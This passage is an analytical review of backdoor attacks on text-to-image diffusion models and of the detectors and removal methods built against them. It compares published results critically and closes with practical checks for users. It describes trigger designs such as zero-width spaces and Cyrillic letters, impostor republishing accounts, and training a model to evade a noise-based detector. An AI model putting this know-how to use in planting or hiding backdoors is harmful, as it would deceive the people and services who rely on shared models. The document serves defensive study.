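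The researchers tested this assumption by masking one ordinary word at a time in triggered prompts and measuring how much the activity of the model's neurons changed. The activity barely changed with the text-encoder attack and VillanDiffusion, as T2IShield and UFID assume. It changed noticeably with BadT2I and EvilEdit, because words other than the trigger still shape the picture.

Masking the trigger itself had a larger effect than masking an ordinary word in all four attacks, particularly in the first denoising steps. NaviT2I looks for this difference. It masks each word in turn, apart from common ones such as "the", and runs only the first step. For each layer of the network, it calculates the average change in the neurons' output, and then adds up the layers:

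$$\delta(c, c') = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n_\ell}\,\lVert A_\ell(c) - A_\ell(c')\rVert_1$$

Here $c$ is the full prompt, $c'$ is the prompt with one word masked, and $A_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ numbers. NaviT2I flags the prompt if one word has a far larger effect than the others.

The first step is enough because the prompt matters most while the picture is still almost pure noise. When the researchers gave the model a triggered prompt for the early steps and then switched to a clean one, it still produced the target, even if most of the steps used the clean prompt.

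The detector is also fast because it stops after one step. It takes 7% to 14% as long as generating a picture, or about as long as three to seven of the usual 50 steps. The time should grow with the number of words in the prompt. The researchers report that T2IShield and UFID take two to five times the normal generation time. For T2IShield, this is far longer than Wang and colleagues' figure for detection alone, but the two figures are consistent if the longer one includes the 39-second search for the trigger.

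On average, NaviT2I scored 20% higher than the best older detector, and it worked on newer models built without a U-Net. BadT2I and EvilEdit are still harder to detect than the other two attacks because their triggers differed less from ordinary words. NaviT2I also needs the model's weights and a few clean prompts.

NaviT2I relies on a more general sign than matching maps or matching pictures, but it still assumes that one word stands out. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* describes a detector that learns how half-finished pictures normally change from one step to the next. It flags prompts that lead to unusual changes, rather than looking for any particular sign of an attack.

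### Few triggers among many prompts

Half of the prompts in T2IShield's test set contained a trigger. On a public website, almost none would. As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered prompts and gives false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and that one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. Out of a million prompts:

| | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 100 | 90 |
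| Clean | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,085 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms, about 0.18%, are real. If the service refused every flagged prompt, it would turn away more than 500 harmless prompts for each one that contains the trigger.

T2IShield's covariance test does worse than this on VillanDiffusion. It detects 95% of the triggers but also flags 23% of clean prompts, so only about 0.04% of its alarms would be real.

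The service could run a slower test on the flagged prompts, such as T2IShield's search for the trigger, which takes 39 seconds per prompt. For every million prompts screened, the search would take about 23 days on one gaming card, compared with 162 days to generate the pictures. The extra computing is manageable, but even if the second test were as accurate as the first and made completely independent mistakes, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 2,500 false ones.

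For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a test would need roughly 33,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 clean prompts, and both T2IShield and UFID had false-alarm rates hundreds of times too high. TERD, which made no mistakes on samples of 50,000 noise inputs, comes close to meeting this standard. In these tests, fixed triggers in the starting noise were far easier to detect than fixed triggers in the prompt.

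A service could also skip detection and rewrite every prompt. *PEPPER* (2025) turns each prompt into a longer, differently worded one meant to produce a similar picture, which often removes or weakens the trigger. The paper found that replacing words with synonyms wasn't enough. Changing a few characters or words can also stop many triggers, according to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), but it doesn't reveal which prompts contained one. Rewriting causes no false alarms, but every user gets a slightly different picture from the one they asked for.

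Testing is more practical for someone who audits a single model before using it. If one downloadable model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test of whole models has the same 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as before, about 15% of its alarms would be real. A false alarm would only mean examining one model more closely.

An auditor who suspects a certain word can also test it in 20 different prompts. A detector with the same rates should flag about 18 of them if the word is a trigger, and about one if it isn't. Some harmless words might cause repeated false alarms, so he should run the same prompts through the original, unaltered model if he can get it.

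A defender first has to suspect the right word, since an input-level detector can't flag a trigger that never appears in a prompt. CLIP's text encoder has about 49,000 tokens. At 14 seconds per picture on a gaming graphics card, trying every token would take about eight days, and trying every pair would take more than a thousand years.

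## What can be detected when the trigger is not fixed?

When the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular word, an auditor can't work through a list of candidates, because people can describe the same scene in too many ways. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that the detection methods T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I caught only 2% to 25.8% of prompts with such a trigger.

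This test comes from the paper that introduced the attack, which also includes results for an unaltered model. On that model, NaviT2I flagged 9.8% of prompts and UFID 18.7%. On the triggered prompts, the figures were 12.0% and 20.1%, so these two detectors did hardly better than chance.

The flexible trigger only partly explains these low figures. In the same test, NaviT2I caught just 22% of the prompts triggering EvilEdit, whose trigger has a fixed wording. The flexible-trigger attack also made the model's response less regular. When that attack had a simpler target, T2IShield's two tests caught 98% and 100% of the triggered prompts, although the trigger was still a meaning rather than a fixed wording.

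Several newer detectors rely on traces that don't depend on the trigger having fixed wording. Nobody seems to have tested them on a trigger defined by meaning, so the evidence for them comes from other attacks.

### Damage around the target

A defender can look for damage to concepts close to the backdoor's target instead of searching for the trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* used the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues to plant a trigger that turns pictures black and white. When given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the model produced a cat in colour.

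Their explanation is geometric. Training pulls the encodings of all triggered prompts towards the target, while the utility loss tries to hold ordinary prompts in place. The researchers define the drift of a prompt $x$ as the difference between its encodings in the backdoored and clean encoders, $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$. For a prompt that differs from the target $x_0$ by a small amount $\delta$, the drift is roughly

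$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes from one prompt to its neighbours. The target barely drifts, so nearly all of its neighbours' drift comes from $J\delta$. Similarly, if you pin a rubber sheet at one point and pull on the rubber around it, the pinned point stays still while the nearby rubber shifts, mostly in the direction of the pull. The researchers' measurements are consistent with this, since drift varied more sharply among prompts near the target than among unrelated ones and was concentrated in a few directions.

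The account fits the coloured cat less well. That prompt contains the words of the target itself, which should be among the least affected.

To measure the damage, the researchers introduced SEMAD, which has two parts. One compares the directions of the two encodings:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

A score of zero means the direction hasn't changed. The test of the black and white backdoor used 120 related prompts without the trigger, which combined 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "grayscale photo", and 120 matching prompts with neutral descriptions. On average, the related prompts drifted 9.43 times as much as the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry style and 1.50 when it was a dog.

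The other part of SEMAD checks whether the pictures got worse. It subtracts the CLIP score of the clean model's picture from the score of the backdoored model's picture. The clean model typically scores about 0.30. With the black and white backdoor, the score for some related prompts fell by 0.10, or about a third.

On average, related prompts lost significantly more than neutral ones (t = −3.61), but if each group contained all 120 prompts, the gap was only about half a standard deviation. With a gap that small, a random related prompt would lose more than a random neutral one only about 63% of the time. An auditor therefore needs many prompts to detect the damage, so the comparison can test a whole model but not a single prompt.

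When the target was a dog, the average loss was no larger for related prompts than for unrelated ones (p = 0.83). The paper describes severe failures among the worst cases, but the evidence for them is weak. The worst 5% of related prompts lost at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 for unrelated prompts, and in the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Textual Inversion also did almost no damage to related prompts.

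Averages over general captions don't show the damage to black and white photos, and SEMAD finds such damage only if the auditor's test prompts include the right style or object. But the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and comparing the encoders requires no images, so scanning thousands of possible targets would probably take little computation.

The comparison requires the clean encoder, which is easy to get for Stable Diffusion. But anyone who has the original can already see that the weights have changed by comparing the two files. It is harder to tell whether the change is a backdoor or harmless fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a clean encoder for comparison, but they tested it only on general prompts. An encoder harmlessly fine-tuned for watercolours might also encode prompts containing "watercolour" differently from the original.

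The drift score would also miss the meaning-based attack, because that attack leaves the text encoder unchanged, so every prompt would score zero. Only the picture comparison could detect it.

### Traces in the weights and the denoising steps

In *STEDiff*, Pan and colleagues introduced a detector alongside their fast attack. The detector checks for the two patterns that the attack exploits, one in the weights and one across the denoising steps. They report a detection rate of up to 99.8%. The defender needs access to the weights, so someone who uses a generator only through a website can't run the detector.

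The 99.8% figure is a best case. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* tested the detector on five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of NDDL, which the paper introduced.

| Attack | Trigger | STEDiff's detector (%) | NDDL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Zero-width space or a set sentence | 99.3 | 99.0 |
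| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| MasqLoRA | "cool car" | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Text encoder | Cyrillic "o" | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| STEDiff's own attack | "A Object:" | 89.3 | 96.8 |

MasqLoRA hides the backdoor in a small add-on file for the model. All five triggers in the test have a fixed wording. The detector doesn't need to know that wording, but the test can't show whether it would still work if the wording varied.

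STEDiff's detector did worst on the attack from the same paper. The shortcuts that make that attack fast may also leave less of the pattern that the detector looks for. Because a model's weights are the same for every prompt, examining them can help to show that the model has a backdoor, but finding which prompts activate it requires observing its behaviour during denoising.

NDDL tracks the attention, the half-finished picture and the predicted noise, and flags unusual changes in them between denoising steps. On BadT2I, its accuracy was between 59% and 64% with any one of the three, and 99% with all three together.

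Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use the predicted noise alone, which a company could share with an outside auditor without handing over its weights. They compare the predictions at neighbouring steps:

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

The predictions normally change smoothly, but they tend to jump when a trigger diverts the picture towards the target. The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to set a normal range for each step, and flags a prompt if even one step goes above its range.

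This method detected some attacks much more accurately than others. Its accuracy was 96% for VillanDiffusion, 94% for BadT2I with a single token as the trigger and 91% for BadT2I with a whole sentence, but only 74% for EvilEdit and 75% for the DreamBooth attack. Its average accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I.

The DreamBooth attack shows why it helps to check many steps. Its trigger causes only small changes at the start and clearer jumps in the middle or later. NaviT2I, which examines only the first step, had an accuracy of 53% on this attack, close to guessing.

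An attacker who knows about the test could train the model to keep its noise predictions smooth. When Wang and colleagues tried this, detection got worse, but the pictures also got worse, with or without the trigger. The defender also has to know the guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture. If this setting differs from the one used for the clean prompts, the normal range is wrong and the test becomes unreliable.

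The papers differ on how hard the attacks are to detect. For EvilEdit, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63% for NaviT2I and about 50% for T2IShield, while the table's source reports 95% and 85% for the same detectors. The source's test of EvilEdit was probably easier, so the 98% for STEDiff's detector is less impressive than it looks.

### Disturbing the attention on purpose

These detectors examine a model as it works normally. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb it and measure how it reacts. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a number $\lambda$ before the softmax turns them into shares:

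$$R_\lambda = \text{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary cross-attention. A smaller $\lambda$ spreads attention more evenly across the words, and a larger one concentrates it on the word with the highest score. For example, if two words have scores of 2 and 1 at some location, they receive 73% and 27% of the attention with $\lambda = 1$, 55% and 45% with $\lambda = 0.2$, and 99.9% and 0.1% with $\lambda = 7$.

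SET runs the model with five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20 and measures how far the output of the cross-attention layers moves from its normal value during the first five denoising steps. It also scales the self-attention, through which different parts of the picture influence each other, because this spreads the disturbance further.

A backdoor can change this reaction in either direction. For two words with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, scores $a$ and $b$, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output near $\lambda = 1$ changes at the rate

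$$\frac{dR}{d\lambda} = p_1\,p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

In the example, the first three factors give 0.73 × 0.27 × 1, or about 0.20. If a trigger took 99% of the attention, the gap between the scores would be about 4.6 and the product only 0.05. The output would react less than usual because the trigger already dominates. A backdoor that instead changes the words' values could make the output react more.

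Li and colleagues prove that clean and triggered prompts react differently to a slight scaling if their average sensitivities differ. They don't prove that the sensitivities differ, and scaling factors such as 0.2 and 20 are far from slight. The evidence for SET therefore comes from its experiments.

A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance whether to look for strong reactions or weak ones. SET instead learns what is normal from 1,000 clean prompts. A small network compresses the measurements for each prompt into a short vector, and training pulls these vectors together around a centre. SET then flags any prompt whose vector falls outside a certain radius of that centre. This requires access to the model's internals, but no examples of triggers.

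Li and colleagues tested SET on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column of the table gives the best AUC among the older detectors, and the detector with the best AUC was not always the same.

| Attack | SET: accuracy (%) | SET: AUC | Best older AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 97.9 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.9 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| BadT2I | 99.3 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| EvilEdit | 65.1 | 0.834 | 0.791 |
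| Sentence structure as trigger | 64.9 | 0.929 | 0.783 |

The attack from *Trigger without Trace*, in the last row, is the closest of these to a meaning-based attack because its trigger has no fixed words. SET ranks its prompts well, with an AUC of 0.93, but classifies only 64.9% of them correctly. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, that accuracy puts the detection rate only about 30 percentage points above the false-alarm rate.

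Unlike the AUC, the accuracy depends on the cut-off. By a rough calculation, a well-placed cut-off would give an accuracy of about 85% here. But SET's cut-off is a radius that has to be chosen from clean prompts alone, and the chosen radius worked badly for this attack.

SET's sensitivity to its settings is a more serious problem. With 1,000 clean prompts for training, its average AUC over the five attacks was 0.95. With 800 it was 0.62, and with 1,200 it was 0.45, worse than guessing. Using the first five denoising steps gave the same 0.95, while the variants labelled 3 and 7 gave 0.42 and 0.68. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts make the normal region too wide, but this hardly explains why adding 200 would lower the AUC from 0.95 to 0.45. The settings that worked may be specific to these five attacks, and a defender facing an unknown attack would have no way to choose suitable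 ones.

A test with an AUC far below 0.5 can still be useful. T2IShield's covariance test had an AUC of 0.055 on the sentence-structure attack, which means it separated triggered prompts from clean ones but rated the triggered ones as cleaner. The attack trains the model to make its attention less regular, and probably makes it less regular than it is on clean prompts. A defender who also flagged prompts that look unusually clean would have caught most of the triggered ones, at least until attackers adjusted.

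### What a flexible trigger costs the attacker

When a trigger has no fixed wording, a defender can't search for a particular phrase. But the trigger also covers many more prompts, and a model can't easily learn to tell the triggering scene apart from similar ones. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* includes a safeguard against accidental activation. Without that safeguard, about 80% of prompts describing only part of the scene set off the backdoor.

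The safeguard reduced this a lot, though not to zero. When one element of the scene was missing, 3% to 18% of prompts still activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 0% to 38% did on SDXL, depending on the element. If partial scenes are much more common than the complete one, accidental activations could still outnumber the intended ones.

None of the 100 unrelated prompts tested on each model activated the backdoor. This test can't rule out an accidental activation rate as high as 3%, which would be very noticeable on a public website, though the rate is probably far lower.

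It is less clear that flexible triggers do more damage to ordinary pictures. The researchers compared pictures from the clean and backdoored models using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. The score was 0.33 for the meaning-based attack, 0.19 for EvilEdit and 0.67 for VillanDiffusion, which uses a fixed trigger. The strongest evidence of damage around a target is the black and white photos that came out in colour, and that attack also used a fixed trigger.

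The meaning-based attack left the FID and CLIP scores for general captions almost unchanged, but those averages did not reflect the damage to black and white photos. An auditor who has the original model could compare its pictures with the suspect model's for prompts close to many possible targets. The auditor would be looking for damage rather than the trigger, so the number of ways to phrase the trigger wouldn't matter.

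## What happens to a backdoor after the model is published?

A backdoor only matters once people use the altered model, and sharing sites make it easy for a republisher to reach them. Anyone can upload a whole image generator to Hugging Face or Civitai, or a single part of one, such as a text encoder. According to Li and colleagues, the three most popular text encoders on Civitai had 114,700, 64,000 and 18,200 downloads when they wrote their 2025 paper. They don't suggest that anyone tampered with these three, but the figures show roughly how far a popular part can spread. Their attack, TWIST, would suit this route well because it takes 25 seconds, needs no training data and changes about 2.4 million of the encoder's 123 million weights.

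An attacker can also pose as a trusted publisher. In the EvilEdit paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of an account called "runwaym1", which ends in the digit 1 and imitates "runwayml", a source of Stable Diffusion 1.5. As with the Cyrillic "o", most people won't notice the difference.

The victim may be a company. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) describes a startup that downloads a compromised model and unknowingly builds a paid service on it, so its customers receive the harmful pictures. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang and colleagues) describes a similar company that first fine-tunes the model on its own data, so the backdoor has to survive that training.

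### Has anyone found one in use?

These four papers describe how a backdoored image generator could reach users, but none of them documents a case in which one did. The closest example is a text classifier on Hugging Face, a BERT model that labels comments as toxic or harmless. Li and colleagues mention that it very probably contained a backdoor and had over 33,000 downloads in a month.

*CLIBE* (2024) reports a scan of 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. The detector flagged three. The most suspicious was a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in the month before the scan. It misclassified 96% of test texts containing a trigger made of unnatural wording rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers hypothesize that the model has a backdoor, but the error rate alone doesn't prove it, because strange wording can also confuse a classifier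 that nobody has tampered with. They reported the model to Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing it on its forum.

Warnings about "malicious models" can also refer to malware, which is a separate problem. Some model file formats can contain code that runs on the user's computer when the file is loaded and could, for example, steal passwords. A backdoor consists only of slightly changed weights, so a virus scanner can't detect it. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, keep out this malware but can still contain a backdoor.

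### Does further training remove it?

Zhai and colleagues trained BadT2I's pixel backdoor for 4,000 steps, with a landscape as the patch, and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary captioned pictures for another 10,000 steps. The backdoor still worked, with a mean squared error of only 0.068 between the patch and the corner of the generated pictures.

Ordinary captions don't contain the trigger, so training on them never pairs a triggered prompt with a normal picture, and nothing in the loss penalises the patch. The weights that produce the patch change only as a side effect of learning other things.

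Zhai and colleagues then trained the model on ordinary pictures with the trigger added to some of the captions. When they put the trigger at the start of the caption, as in the attack, the backdoor disappeared quickly and the error rose to that of a clean model. When they put it at random positions, the backdoor faded slowly. In CLIP, a trigger at the start affects the encoding of the whole prompt, while one in the middle affects only the encoding of what follows. Training with triggers at random positions therefore probably makes the model unlearn only part of the backdoor.

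In their introduction, Wang and colleagues report that EvilEdit's backdoor has a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning all the weights, but in the section on the experiment they report up to 80% after the same number of steps. The graph of the results runs to 15,000 steps, so "1,500" may also be a mistake. "Up to" is an odd way to report survival, because it gives only the best case for the attacker.

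Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, which had started at a 100% success rate, but didn't remove it. The training pictures were of Pokémon, and their captions presumably rarely mention beautiful cats. Fine-tuning on cat photos might weaken this particular backdoor more, but a company that didn't know about it would choose such photos only by chance.

### Clipping the picture at every step

The simplest countermeasure clips the sampler's estimate of the finished image to the normal pixel range (−1 to 1) at every step, without changing the model.

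BadDiffusion's formulas suggest why this helps. If the steps are small and the input contains the trigger, the estimate works out at roughly

$$\hat x_0 \approx y + \frac{(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})^2}{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,r$$

where $y$ is the target and $r$ the trigger. Take a pixel with the value 1 in the target and −1 in the trigger. Early in the process, when $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is 0.1, the estimate is 1 − 4.05, or about −3. A little earlier, at 0.01, it is about −48. The backdoor needs these impossible values to remove the trigger at the right rate, and clipping replaces them with −1, so the process leaves the path to the target. For ordinary noise, the estimate should be close to a real picture, and there is little to cut off.

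In one test of BadDiffusion, the trigger was a grey box, the target was a hat and the poison rate was 20%. Clipping raised the error between the output and the hat from 0.00001 to 0.109, while the FID of ordinary pictures barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90. A defender can use clipping without knowing what the trigger is or whether one exists.

The same calculation may explain why VillanDiffusion mostly survives clipping with fast samplers. With the doubled correction for samplers that add no noise, the extra term becomes $-(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r$, which is never stronger than the trigger. The estimate for the example pixel would be 1.9 instead of −3, so clipping would remove much less. Clipping also shouldn't stop triggers in the prompt, because those attacks use no correction.

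### Cutting out the channels that respond to the trigger

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) removes the backdoor from the network itself. The defender needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the attack. Like Elijah and TERD, the method first reconstructs a trigger in the starting noise. It searches for a pattern that makes the model produce similar pictures every time. Clean models also have such patterns, but these tend to produce plain black pictures or meaningless noise, so the search penalises pictures that are too simple or too random.

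The next stage measures how much each channel contributes to the backdoor. (A channel is one of the many feature maps that a layer computes side by side.) Deleting channels one at a time and testing the model after each deletion would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient:

$$I_i = \sum_k \left|\theta_{ik}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{ik}}\right|$$

Here the $\theta_{ik}$ are the weights of channel $i$. Each product is roughly the change in the loss if that weight became zero. The program calculates this score for clean noise and for noise with the reconstructed trigger, then deletes the channels whose scores differ most. Deleting 1–2% of the channels was enough to remove the backdoor, compared with 7–13% for pruning that ignores the trigger. Deleting scattered single weights often failed because the backdoor returned when the model was later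 fine-tuned.

The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model to restore its ability to make ordinary pictures, using the unpruned model's predictions as a guide. The backdoored model can generate the training pictures, so the defender doesn't need a clean dataset.

Jiang and colleagues lowered the attack success rate by an average of 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the attack and model. Where the drop was only 78 points, the cruder pruning method achieved exactly the same drop, so the attack had probably worked only about 78% of the time to begin with. The FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1. Jiang and colleagues consider this a minimal loss, but how much it matters depends on the original FID. The TrojDiff models that Chen and colleagues trained on small photos had FIDs below 5, which a rise of 4 would nearly double.

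The pruning worked even when the reconstructed trigger was poor at setting off the backdoor. It still requires a reconstructed trigger, though, and Truong and Le report that Elijah and TERD often fail to reconstruct complex triggers or triggers planted at a low poison rate. Jiang and colleagues tested only triggers in the starting noise, on models that take no text.

### Unlearning a trigger that the defender knows

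The fine-tuning test on BadT2I suggested that triggers in the prompt can be countered by training the model to treat a triggered prompt as an ordinary one. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, do this without a clean model by using the backdoored model as its own teacher. Its noise prediction for a prompt without the trigger becomes the training target for the same prompt with the trigger.

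They also train the cross-attention maps to match. The clean prompt has no map for the trigger, so they tried random noise, a blank map and the map of a random word in its place. The table shows the results for BadT2I's pixel and style backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 prompts per test. People judged whether the patch or the style was still there. The quality score, CLIP-IQA, automatically rates how good a picture looks, and higher is better.

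| Method | Pixel: removed (%) | Pixel: quality | Style: removed (%) | Style: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Noise predictions only | 97 | 0.693 | 90 | 0.705 |
| With attention, random noise | 100 | 0.689 | 85 | 0.714 |
| With attention, blank map | 98 | 0.707 | 93 | 0.716 |
| With attention, random word | 45 | 0.668 | 76 | 0.712 |
| Older concept-erasing method | 20 | 0.584 | 59 | 0.714 |

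The paper's headline figures of 100% and 93% come from two different versions of the method, so a defender would have to know the kind of backdoor to get both. The blank map does nearly as well on both kinds. The test used only 100 prompts, so the blank map's advantage over matching the noise predictions alone (one percentage point for pixel backdoors, three for style backdoors) could easily be due to chance.

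The quality scores rose after the removal, but this is weak evidence that the removal did no harm. The patch itself may have lowered the earlier scores, and CLIP-IQA doesn't measure whether a picture fits its prompt. Any damage the attack did to the model's output on ordinary prompts also remains, because the backdoored model is the teacher.

The defender doesn't need to know the whole trigger to remove a backdoor. When the trigger was "New Trigger", Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues removed the pixel backdoor 99% of the time using only the word "New", and 95% of the time using only "Trigger". But having to know even one word of the trigger is still a demanding requirement.

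Earlier in 2025, several of the same researchers tried another approach in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025). They compared half-finished pictures made with and without the trigger, found the regions that differed, and replaced those regions with the clean version. This removed the patch from all of about 100 pictures, with a quality score of 0.702. It only partly removed the black and white style, because a style affects the whole picture rather than a particular region.

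Jha and colleagues call this unlearning, but their formulas repair each picture as the model generates it and don't change the weights. The formulas also require the picture that the model makes without the trigger, and anyone who can produce that picture could use it instead. Retraining the model is more useful because the retrained model is safe to share with people who don't know about the trigger.

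### Cleaning a model from one suspicious prompt

A defender is more likely to have a suspicious prompt than to know which part of it is the trigger, so the method in *Backdoor Sentinel* starts with such a prompt. Its detector looks for jumps in the predicted noise and records the denoising steps at which they occur. An auditor can run the detector without the model's weights, but the company that owns the model needs them to remove the backdoor.

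Wang and colleagues ask a language model to write 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt, adding details before or after the original wording without changing it, so the trigger, whatever it is, stays in every version. The backdoored model and a second image generator, the reference model, each make a picture for every prompt. The reference model can have backdoors of its own, as long as it responds normally to the flagged prompt.

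The training aims to make the backdoored model denoise the reference pictures correctly when it receives the triggered prompts. It also aims to make the model's predictions for the reference pictures point in a different direction from its predictions for its own bad pictures, which breaks up the path to the target. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found the jumps. It takes 50 steps, or about three minutes on an A100.

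The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID here compares ordinary pictures with those of a clean model, rather than with real photos.

| Attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single token as trigger | 100 | 0 | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence as trigger | 100 | 0 | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8 | 4 | 36.28 | 44.36 |
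| DreamBooth | 92.9 | 2 | 54.80 | 35.11 |
| Average | 84.9 | 1.5 | 42.89 | 42.40 |

The cleaning made ordinary pictures worse for three of the four attacks, by 11% for the single token, 13% for the sentence and 22% for EvilEdit. The average doesn't show this loss because the DreamBooth attack had damaged its model so badly that training on pictures from a clean model improved it. The claim that the method disables 98.5% of triggered prompts is also slightly overstated, since 15% of them didn't produce the target even before the cleaning.

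It still did much better than the alternatives in the same test. UCE, a method that edits the model so that the trigger means nothing, left the attacks with an average success rate of 23% and more than doubled the FID to 90.21. This approach has a particular problem with EvilEdit, which overwrites the meaning of an ordinary phrase. Erasing the new meaning doesn't bring back the old one, but pictures from a reference model can restore it.

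Limiting the training to the suspicious denoising steps also helped. When Wang and colleagues spread the same 50 training steps over the whole denoising process, the average success rate fell only to 30%. For the sentence trigger, 200 training steps lowered the success rate to 0.3%, but the FID rose to 50.62.

The cleaning depends on the detector flagging a prompt that contains the trigger. If it flags a harmless prompt instead, the cleaning doesn't train the model on the trigger. The detector did poorly against EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and was right only 66% of the time against the same attack on SDXL. A model with several backdoors would presumably need a flagged prompt for each one.

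### What can a user do without knowing the trigger?

Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has no suspicious prompt to start from, so the most useful thing to check is where the file came from. The user should read the account name character by character or, better, follow a link from the developer's own website.

A file hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, gives stronger evidence. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so if the SHA-256 hash of the download matches the one the developer published, the two files are almost certainly identical. The published hash has to come from the developer, because a republisher who altered the file can post the altered file's hash beside it. A match doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the original, for instance from poisoned web data.

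Hashes don't help with shared fine-tuned models, since these are supposed to differ from the original. If the description says that only the image part has changed, the user can replace the text encoder with the original one. This removes any backdoor in the encoder, whatever its trigger, including TWIST's and the one that produces images of Rick Astley. It doesn't remove BadT2I or EvilEdit backdoors, which alter the image part.

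A more technical user can subtract the original weights from the new ones to see where they differ. Fine-tuning a whole model changes nearly all of its weights a little. TWIST changes a single matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers, and EvilEdit changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Such a pattern is a good reason to distrust a model whose publisher says he trained it in the usual way. It isn't proof, because harmless model editing and low-rank adapters can leave similar traces. An attacker could also obscure the pattern by fine-tuning the model after planting the backdoor, and EvilEdit's backdoor would probably survive the fine-tuning.

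Users who write in English can also delete any character in their prompts that isn't on an ordinary English keyboard. This removes zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters, including any that came with a copied prompt, but it won't help if the trigger is made of ordinary words, such as "beautiful cat".
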